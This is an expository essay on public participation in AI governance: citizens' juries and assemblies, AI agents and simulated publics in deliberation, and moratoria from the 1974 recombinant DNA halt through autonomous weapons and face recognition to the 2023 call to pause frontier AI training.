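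Participants found regulation much harder to discuss. They had considered each use separately, so they struggled to think of rules that would suit both a cancer scan and a supermarket loyalty card. Most expected the government to be involved, but preferred it to fund an independent regulator without controlling it. Some wanted an international body, because companies could move their work to countries with weaker rules. One Londoner worried that "you can only regulate things when there's a problem", which is close to the Collingridge dilemma.

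The timetable may explain some of this difficulty, because the organisers left regulation until the end, after participants had spent most of their time on other questions. The participants' reluctance to write one rule for everything was also sensible. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm.

The design of the Royal Society's dialogue also made it unlikely to show whether people wanted any of the research to stop, though it could show which uses they disliked. The Society wanted to learn what people thought, but also to raise awareness of machine learning and demonstrate its potential. Because so many of the examples were already in use, participants came to see further development as inevitable, and one wrote on a poster, "Machine learning is here to stay – get used to it". The exercise did not cover employment, drones or automated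 decisions by government in any detail, although participants raised some of these subjects anyway.

Afterwards, 244 people joined an online community for five weeks of activities spread over three months. Nearly four times as many were uncomfortable with a machine looking after children as with one looking after older people. When the organisers asked what would ease their concerns, many participants wanted evidence from trials and a human who could take control, but some thought nothing would reassure them. Asking this resembled the deficit model, because the organisers were treating concern as something to overcome.

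Ipsos MORI acknowledged that the discussions were meant to illustrate people's reasons, not to measure how common those reasons were. Its report therefore mostly uses words such as "some" and "many", so a reader can't tell whether "many" means twenty of the 73 participants or fifty.

### Later juries and assemblies

Later exercises tended to give people more time and ask for a more definite result.

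| Exercise | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society discussions, 2016 | 73 in four places | One evening, or an evening and a day | Reasons for accepting or rejecting particular uses |
| Juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | 36 in two juries | Five days | Votes on four cases |
| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, 2024 | 24 | September to December | 25 recommendations |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Four days | 20 proposals |

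The 2019 juries met in Manchester and Coventry. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, helped pay for them because it was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population, and paid each £500.

The jurors compared three invented systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. Another was as accurate as an expert and could explain them partly. The third was more accurate than any expert but gave almost no explanation. van der Veer and colleagues recorded these votes for the system that jurors would choose:

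| Case | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors thought that a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they also wanted people to be able to spot and challenge bias. Doctors had seemed to want something different in an earlier survey, where 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

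This result was useful to a regulator because a universal right to an explanation might have made medical systems worse in a way patients would not want. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used the findings in their guidance, where they tell organisations to consider the context of a decision.

The result is less secure than the votes on kidneys suggest. The jurors had met a kidney patient but not a defendant, which may have affected how they compared the cases. The two juries also disagreed about hiring, even though they had the same materials and witnesses, so the conclusion from a single jury would have depended on the city. Fourteen of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split equally between all three.

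The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), which is separate from the Royal Society, planned a jury on automated decisions with support from the AI company DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement* (Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, 2018) defines AI as ethical if its design and use follow the public's values, which experts and citizens work out through discussion together. This definition goes too far on its own, since a majority might calmly discuss and then approve a system that mistreats an unpopular minority. The RSA relied on human rights law to prevent the worst abuses.

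The RSA's survey with the polling company YouGov is a better argument for dialogue. Only 9% of respondents knew that automated systems helped make decisions in criminal justice, yet 60% opposed using them there. Most opponents must have been reacting to something they had just heard about, and a citizens' jury would give them time to learn about it and decide whether they still objected.

IPPOSI, which brings together patients' organisations, scientists and industry, ran Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jurors called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation and thought AI should always work alongside humans.

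The Swiss assembly had a broader subject, and its members chose their own priorities, reducing eight groups of issues to five. They proposed a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up, and they wanted to limit how much AI systems could decide by themselves, but they did not propose a moratorium.

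By the end, the participants had on average become more favourable to AI, perhaps because they had learned that some of their fears were mistaken. But the main introductory speaker, Marcel Salathé, came from the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped to fund the assembly. One of the proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient.

This looks bad, though it does not prove that the sponsor influenced the result. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the members might have wanted to fund university research regardless of who spoke. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people who are new to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. A second assembly with different speakers would be better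 evidence than a high score from the first.

### Using AI to include more people

Most of these exercises involved fewer than a hundred people. In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) put the typical size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. They argued that AI could help many more take part by translating between languages, summarising thousands of comments and helping to keep discussions civil, while people made the decisions. They acknowledged that AI summaries often give too little space to minority opinions.

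A trial in the London borough of Camden, about social care rather than AI, combined a large consultation with a small dialogue. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents said what mattered to them, and 41 residents then met in three online sessions to discuss social care. Their ideas went back to the wider population for comment before the smaller group reached its conclusions. The organisers tried turning off the video for part of the discussions, but several participants said they would have preferred to see each other.

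AI can also speak for people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities. Each person took part in three ways, by joining a discussion directly, by sending an AI agent that had interviewed them in their place, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than relying on the single system. On a satisfaction scale where the single system is 0 and direct discussion is 100, the agents scored 68.

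Even in the direct discussions, the other four speakers were AI agents. The experiment therefore shows that people like to speak for themselves, but it cannot show how being represented by an agent compares with taking part in a real assembly.

The same researchers ran almost 6,000 discussions between agents that represented invented people. Agents had more influence over the budget when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and their influence also depended on which company's AI model they used. A human facilitator can ask a talkative person to let others speak, but a system of agents would need rules to stop people gaining power by telling their agents to be pushier or by choosing a better model.

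In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and can then join discussions while the user is away. The agents' opinions were more alike when they relied on memory than when they had just interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But some agents were apparently expressing the AI model's usual opinion instead of their users'.

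Some researchers and companies have replaced all the participants with an AI model. They ask it to answer as, say, a retired nurse from Leeds, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports that venture-backed firms already sell these "synthetic audiences".

A simulated public can match the average opinion of a real one but miss how much people disagree. If half of a town gives a new police camera 0 out of 10 and the other half gives it 10, a simulation in which everybody gives it 5 has the correct average but shows no dispute. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which simulated publics have recognisable political patterns but less diversity than real ones. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies for invented people, all 1,000 discussions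 ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had agents divide a budget instead, partly to produce some disagreement.

Better simulations might fix this, but they would not answer the objection that simulated citizens cannot consent. A doctor who is almost certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and a government that can accurately forecast what citizens would decide still needs their permission. The real people whose data helped to build the simulation have not authorised its use to represent them either. Low and colleagues point out that people in a simulation have no way to see, approve or correct what it attributes to them.

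Their website partly addresses this objection, because users choose to have an agent and can edit or withdraw what it has said. But an agent may join a discussion without its user knowing, and the website's weekly email highlights only one of the agent's actions. A user who never opens the email has agreed to be represented, but has hardly agreed to each opinion the agent expresses.

One defence of simulating public opinion is that the alternative may be worse. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which considers its use in law, argues for comparing it with what would realistically happen otherwise. Many authorities consult nobody, and American agencies have received millions of fake comments on proposed rules. This is a good reason to rehearse a public dialogue with a simulation. *Beyond the Townhall* suggests that a simulated audience can show which questions the public might ask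 about a project, but not how many people would need to ask them. Organisers could use it to find gaps in their briefing materials before real participants arrive. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used data from a real South Korean deliberation about two nuclear reactors, argues against letting simulated participants replace the public in policy decisions.

### Size, framing and power

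Critics of public dialogues often object first to the small number of participants. If one person in twenty holds a particular view, a randomly chosen jury of 18 has about a 40% chance of including nobody who holds it. For an assembly of 40, the chance is about 13%. Percentages from small groups are also unreliable. Even with perfect random selection, a result of 50% from 36 people has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with about 3 points for the Royal Society's survey.

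Defenders reply that a dialogue is for finding out why people hold their opinions. The Royal Society's survey showed that more people saw risks than benefits in driverless cars, and the discussions showed what might change their minds, such as tests on icy roads and in heavy rain. This reply works as long as organisers don't present the recommendations of forty people as the view of the public. Holding several juries also helps, because juries can disagree, as those in Manchester and Coventry did.

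Framing by the sponsor is harder to deal with, because every dialogue needs a question and a sponsor. Publishing the materials, as the organisers of the 2019 juries did, lets critics look for bias afterwards. Having a company and its opponents approve the question and the speakers beforehand would be better still. Letting participants choose the issues, as in Switzerland, also reduces the sponsor's control, but they will still tend to choose issues the speakers have mentioned.

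The most damaging criticism is that participants usually have no power over the outcome. But Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion led to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban. RTÉ reported that an Irish parliamentary committee had called for an assembly on AI, and the committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

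Giving participants the final decision raises a different objection, because voters did not elect them and cannot remove them. Requiring the government to reply avoids this, since elected politicians still decide but must give their reasons. This requirement may not be enough if the government replies politely and does nothing.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposed a stronger process for the United States, in which a hundred randomly selected citizens would serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. This would give the citizens real power, but experts from government and industry would compile the citizens' training materials, so companies would help to teach the people who were choosing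 their rules.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from their framing of the issues, but it would still need to persuade governments to act, because only they could make the companies obey its decisions.

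## Moratoria and bans on particular research and uses

The juries and assemblies in Britain, Ireland and Switzerland could only make recommendations, and companies went on developing AI while the participants talked. Scientists who call for a moratorium want the work itself to stop. For that to happen, somebody has to settle four questions:

1. What has to stop?
2. Who has to stop?
3. How will anyone check?
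4. What will end the halt?

If nobody specifies exactly what a moratorium covers, each laboratory can decide that the danger lies in somebody else's work. If the moratorium leaves out some of the people able to do the work, they gain at the expense of those who stopped. Without checks, anyone who cheats gains the same advantage. A moratorium with no agreed end may turn into a ban, or people may lose patience and resume the work.

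A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. For example, people will more readily trust their rivals without inspections for six months than for ten years.

### The DNA letter of 1974

Scientists who want to halt some part of AI often point to molecular biology, where researchers agreed to stop some experiments and did. This began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A possible next step was to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, a former director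 of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to splice DNA, so it was no longer enough for one laboratory to hold back. Biologists who heard Boyer describe the method at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974.

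In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was building new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other, that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before experimenting with other animal DNA.

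The text was precise about what had to stop, and it needed to be. When *Nature* reprinted it, the journal dropped a word, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought the altered version forbade research he had been doing for years.

The answers to the other questions look weaker. The signatories addressed everyone in the field but had no authority over any of them, and they proposed no checks. But they did say that the halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and that an international meeting early in 1975 would discuss whether they had. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and would be delaying worthwhile experiments.

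Everyone complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this claim depends on what scientists knew of each other's work, which was a good deal. Boyer and Cohen, the leading experts in the technique, had both signed the call for the moratorium and were among those giving up experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

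### From a halt to graded rules

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists also attended and agreed beforehand to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, later recalled that worry about the dangers led to the meeting but most people there were more excited about the research, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*.

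On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the moratorium to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. The scientists still had very little evidence about the hazards, but they had a better idea of how to prevent dangerous molecules from spreading. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on "biological containment", which meant weakening the bacteria so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. The signatories had allowed the halt to end once scientists could either evaluate the hazards better or prevent their spread better, and better prevention now looked achievable.

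On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described who might sue the scientists if something went wrong and which government departments might start to regulate them. This made the participants more eager to settle the matter themselves. The next morning, a large majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' final statement. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

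In place of the moratorium, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of precaution:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; only laboratory staff may enter |
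| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could seriously harm people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

The precautions were to be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Some experiments still had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. Large-scale work, meaning more than ten litres of culture, also had to wait if the bacteria could make something harmful.

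The limit on volume makes sense because weakening bacteria reduces the risk from each one without removing it:

expected survivors = number of bacteria that escape × chance that each one survives

The NIH's 1976 guidelines required one class of weakened bacteria to have a survival rate of about 1 in 100 million outside the laboratory. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. At that rate, about ten bacteria would survive if a millilitre went down the drain, and about 100,000 would survive if ten litres did.

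The scientists also gained a means of enforcement. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold the money. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an AI safety institute, that companies apparently followed the rules too, although they were free to ignore them. Companies had more money than universities to spend on safety.

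The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then experience suggested that the dangers were small, and scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a known incident, according to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). Grace concluded that the conference probably averted no disaster, because there was hardly any danger. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to stop, but much poorer evidence that such a halt would protect people from something really dangerous, since nobody found out how well the containment would have worked.

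### Who was missing from Asilomar

On the third morning, the participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, signed by the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith and others. The signatories did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely by themselves, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

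Senator Edward Kennedy made a similar complaint, that the scientists were making public policy "in private". *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay about gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, extends this complaint to how the scientists defined risk. They concentrated on organisms accidentally escaping from a laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and the participants did not consider what would happen if companies released modified organisms on purpose. When companies later did so by selling genetically modified crops, the neglected questions about farmers, food and ownership led to years of conflict.

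Berg replied that those uses were still far off in 1975, and that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on experiments people were about to do. He also thought that the public trusted the result because journalists had been present. This reasonably defends the choice of topics, but it doesn't justify the choice of participants. People who live next to a laboratory have as much at stake if bacteria escape as people who work in it, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

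The guests were not the obvious experts on the risk they had chosen. During one debate, Anderson asked panel members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Self-interest may also have affected their judgment. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed scientists who believed their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, thought he would probably have explained away the danger if the experiment had been his own.

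### Why the biologists could stop

The British astronomer Martin Rees, whose views Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement was easier to reach in the 1970s because the field was small and there was less competition and commercial pressure. The scientists also expected the halt to end, and it lasted only about seven months, which was short enough for a doctoral student to wait out. A rival who broke the agreement would have had to hide the results, and so would have missed the main reward for a discovery, which was publishing it first.

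*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces controversies over commercialisation to the gene-cloning experiments of the 1970s, including those planned in Berg's laboratory. But the scientists who stopped their experiments had no customers waiting for a product.

A Quartz article comparing AI developers with the biologists describes chatbot companies releasing products they admit are imperfect to stay ahead of rivals. Public agencies don't fund most of these companies' work, so they can't enforce a halt by withholding grants. A company can also profit from methods it keeps secret, whereas a biologist seeking credit for a discovery had to disclose it. AI models are also harder to contain, because companies deliberately release them to millions of people.

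Some of the biologists doubted that they could repeat their success. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that participants at a reunion twenty-five years later agreed that the original model no longer suited even biotechnology, where opinions had hardened and commercial interests had grown. Berg wrote in 2004 that a similar conference on embryonic stem cells would end in acrimony, because people disagreed about values as well as hazards.

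Blue and Hogan mainly criticize the Future of Life Institute, which held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles, and Blue and Hogan argue that it let developers set the terms of debate, as the biologists' original meeting had. For a moratorium, the difference in timing between the two meetings matters more. The biologists had paused their research before they met, so they had to decide on what conditions to resume it. The AI researchers had not paused theirs, so they could approve the principles and continue the same work. The institute asked for a pause only in 2023.

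### Joy's proposal and the replies

Bill Joy wanted to stop far more research than the biologists did. In a 2000 *Wired* article, he pointed out that building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and large factories. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would one day let small groups cause comparable destruction using mainly knowledge, and that some products of these technologies might be able to copy themselves. Controlling materials would not be enough, so he proposed limiting the search for that knowledge.

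Joy did not specify which research was too dangerous, and a great deal of ordinary medicine and computing falls within the three fields. Everyone in the world would have to comply. To check that they did, he suggested a system like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. He also suggested that scientists take an oath and report colleagues who broke it. He recognised that inspections would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He offered no condition for resuming the research, since relinquishment is meant to last.

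Joy's precedent supports only part of this. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention banning them followed in 1972. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it. Governments had also given up only one use of microbiology, and researchers continued to study anthrax to make vaccines.

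Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that the technologies were inevitable. John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave almost the opposite answer. They criticized Joy for imagining technology advancing while society stood still. In practice, governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements all change what a technology becomes. Genetic engineering had recently seemed unstoppable, but by 2000 opposition to genetically modified food had put the industry on the defensive. Brown and Duguid also thought Joy treated distant possibilities, such as robots that reproduce, as if they were nearly here.

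Brown and Duguid were right to be sceptical about the timing, since self-copying nanotechnology has still not arrived a quarter of a century later. Their main argument works best for products that spread slowly enough for people to object, as modified food did. Joy was worried about an accident or attack that would be over before a court could meet, and Wiener had made the same argument about speed. Society also reacts only if somebody raises the alarm, so articles like Joy's are part of the process that Brown and Duguid were relying on. Their reply is a good reason not to give up whole fields of knowledge, but it doesn't remove the need to stop particular projects.

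### Autonomous weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning the public about armed robots in 2007. He objected mainly that they could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, as the laws of war require. A camera can detect a person, but no programmer could write a definition of "civilian" precise enough for a computer to apply. A soldier may have to work out, for example, that a man with a rifle is guarding his sheep. In 2009 Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on armed robots.

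An objection to what autonomous weapons can currently do implies a moratorium, since better machines might overcome it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do, because soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear or anger, which robots do not feel. He therefore supported a halt until machines could follow the laws of war at least as well as people, but opposed a ban. Many campaigners think that a machine should never decide to kill someone, however accurate it becomes. Both sides could support a halt now but disagree about what should end it.

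In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator on unlawful killings, asked countries to adopt national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on international rules. His proposal was close to the biologists' approach of stopping first and then meeting, but governments did not adopt it.

In *Nature* in May 2015, Stuart Russell wrote that AI and robotics researchers had to take a position on autonomous weapons, as physicists had on nuclear weapons and chemists on chemical ones. He argued that doing nothing amounted to voting for autonomous weapons, and he asked scientific societies to hold debates at their meetings, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers and let members vote.

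The best-known result was a petition two months later. It recorded the AI and robotics researchers who signed but not those who read it and disagreed, whereas a vote by members of these societies would have counted both. A vote would also have been harder to win, because many members work on military projects, and in 1959 the ACM could not even agree how far to involve itself in such questions.

The July 2015 letter argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap and need no rare materials, so they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover defensive systems, such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. But an army can use the same weapon to defend a position or attack a town, and people disagree about how much control is meaningful. For example, an officer who has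 two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer has control only in a technical sense.

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an autonomous weapon relies on sensors and a stored description of a target, so its operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons do not use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a human pilot makes the decisions.

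A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would be very difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Even after an attack, public information often does not show how much a human was involved. Investigators might have to examine the weapon's code and its records of past missions, which armies would be reluctant to hand over.

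Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and decides by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a proposal. Before the conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

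At the conference, most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The final text uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November the members gave the experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

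The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty on autonomous weapons was still possible. But Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to complete one by the end of 2026. 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in October. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate".

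The critics have the better case if the aim is a halt, because the decision does not require anyone to stop building or using autonomous weapons while the experts work. It also leaves open which weapons the rules will cover, whether they will bind anybody and how anyone would check compliance. The Red Cross is clearer about what should stop. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would ban a drone that hunts for anyone carrying a rifle but could still allow an automatic gun that shoots down missiles.

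A treaty would not bind the terrorists mentioned in the 2015 letter, but it could stop arms companies from mass-producing and exporting autonomous weapons, which would make them harder for terrorists to get. This would work less well if a small group could build an effective weapon from a commercial drone and free software, as the argument that these weapons are cheap implies.

### Face recognition

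In June 2020, the ACM's US policy committee called for the suspension of face recognition, which was already on sale, wherever governments or companies could foresee harm to people's rights. The committee considered the technology too immature and biased to use safely without proper safeguards.

An apparently accurate face-recognition system can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people, ten of whom are on a police watch list. The system spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, so the police receive nine correct alerts and about fifty false ones. If the rate of false alarms is ten times higher for one ethnic group, its members are ten times as likely to be stopped by mistake. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested many face-matching programs and often found differences at least that large, with false matches 10 to 100 times more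 common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

The committee wanted the suspension to last until comprehensive law was in place, and it proposed principles for that law, including public information about error rates and legal responsibility for harm. Laboratories could continue their research, which might reduce the errors. But the test of foreseeable harm left much to the judgment of the people using the technology, so a police chief who expected no harm could carry on. The committee could not order anyone to stop, and it proposed no inspectors for the suspension itself.

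The companies that had announced halts earlier that month could at least control their own sales:

| Company | What it stopped | Stated ending | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling general-purpose face recognition | None | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of its face recognition product | One year | In 2021 it extended the halt until further notice |
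| Microsoft | Sales to US police | A national law based on human rights | In 2024 it also barred US police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition |

Amazon had hoped that a one-year halt on sales would give Congress time to write rules. When Congress did not, the company extended the halt indefinitely rather than resume sales without them. This was more cautious than its original promise, but it also turned the moratorium into something like a ban that Amazon could lift whenever it wished.

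IBM had promised to give up "general purpose" face recognition, a term that leaves room for a system built for one customer. The company said the British contract was consistent with this promise because the system was not for mass surveillance, but critics thought IBM had broken its promise. Amazon faced a similar question in 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, the Amazon product that includes face recognition. The FBI said it would use Rekognition to find things such as weapons in images, but outsiders could not easily check which features it was using.

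The greater weakness was that few companies took part. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web, and several specialist firms continued to sell face searches to police, so a department that lost one supplier could find another. The pauses probably did more to draw attention to the problem than to reduce searches, and they cost the three companies little because none of them depended on police customers.

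### Why narrow halts attracted scientists

Grace found that the organisers of the 1974 moratorium kept its list of experiments short, partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it. The ACM committee limited its call to harmful uses, and the 2015 letter left out defensive weapons and all civilian AI. Joy's proposal covered most of three fields, and no comparable group of scientists agreed to carry it out.

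One reason is that a narrow halt requires fewer researchers to give up their work. If thirty researchers in a field of a thousand do the work in question, only those thirty have to stop, and the rest need only approve. A general halt would require all thousand to stop. Support from people who lose nothing is useful, but it is weaker evidence of conviction than Curtiss's decision to stop his own experiments.

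People can also support a narrow proposal for different reasons. Sharkey and Arkin could both oppose the autonomous weapons of their day while disagreeing about future ones. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still object to a face-matching program that leads to wrongful arrests. A general halt on AI requires agreement about where the field is going, which researchers have never had. A general halt is also harder to define, and the vagueness alarms people, as Weizenbaum's word "obscene" alarmed McCarthy.

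The comparison is not entirely fair to proposals for a general halt. Joy wrote an article rather than a petition, so nobody knows how many scientists would have signed one. The 2023 letter asking for a pause in training the largest models collected more signatures in total than the 2015 letter on weapons, but signatures from the public make it hard to compare support among scientists.

Support among scientists also doesn't mean that a halt will succeed, because other people may have to give something up. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them, and armies could keep the lasers that measure distance and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are already in use on battlefields. Computer scientists can sign a letter against them without changing jobs, but a ban would require armies that rely on them to change how they fight.

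## Calls to pause the most advanced AI

Scientists have supported halts in biology, weapons and face recognition, but each covered a small part of its field. In March 2023, thousands of people called for a much broader halt to the training of any AI system more powerful than the best one then on sale. Two more public statements followed, in October 2025 and July 2026. All three come up in arguments about "pausing AI", but only the first was a call for a pause in the ordinary sense.

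| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research |
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| How long | At least six months | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | No slowdown requested yet |
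| Signatures | 31,810 | 134,015 | 1,171, later more than 1,300 |
| Who signed | Researchers, technology executives, the public | Researchers, politicians, religious leaders, celebrities, the public | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the first two, publishes their counts of signatures.

### What would have to stop

The 2023 signatories asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research could continue, as the organisers stressed in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

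The request was fairly narrow, but a laboratory would have had trouble telling whether it applied. "More powerful" could mean more capable, which developers find out only after training a model, or trained with more computing, which they choose beforehand. The organisers' FAQs describe the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not have checked.

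The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use this standard because it is hard to meet, and nobody has come close to meeting it for a large language model. Six months was far too short to do so, and laboratories that resumed training on schedule would have had protocols that fell well below the standard.

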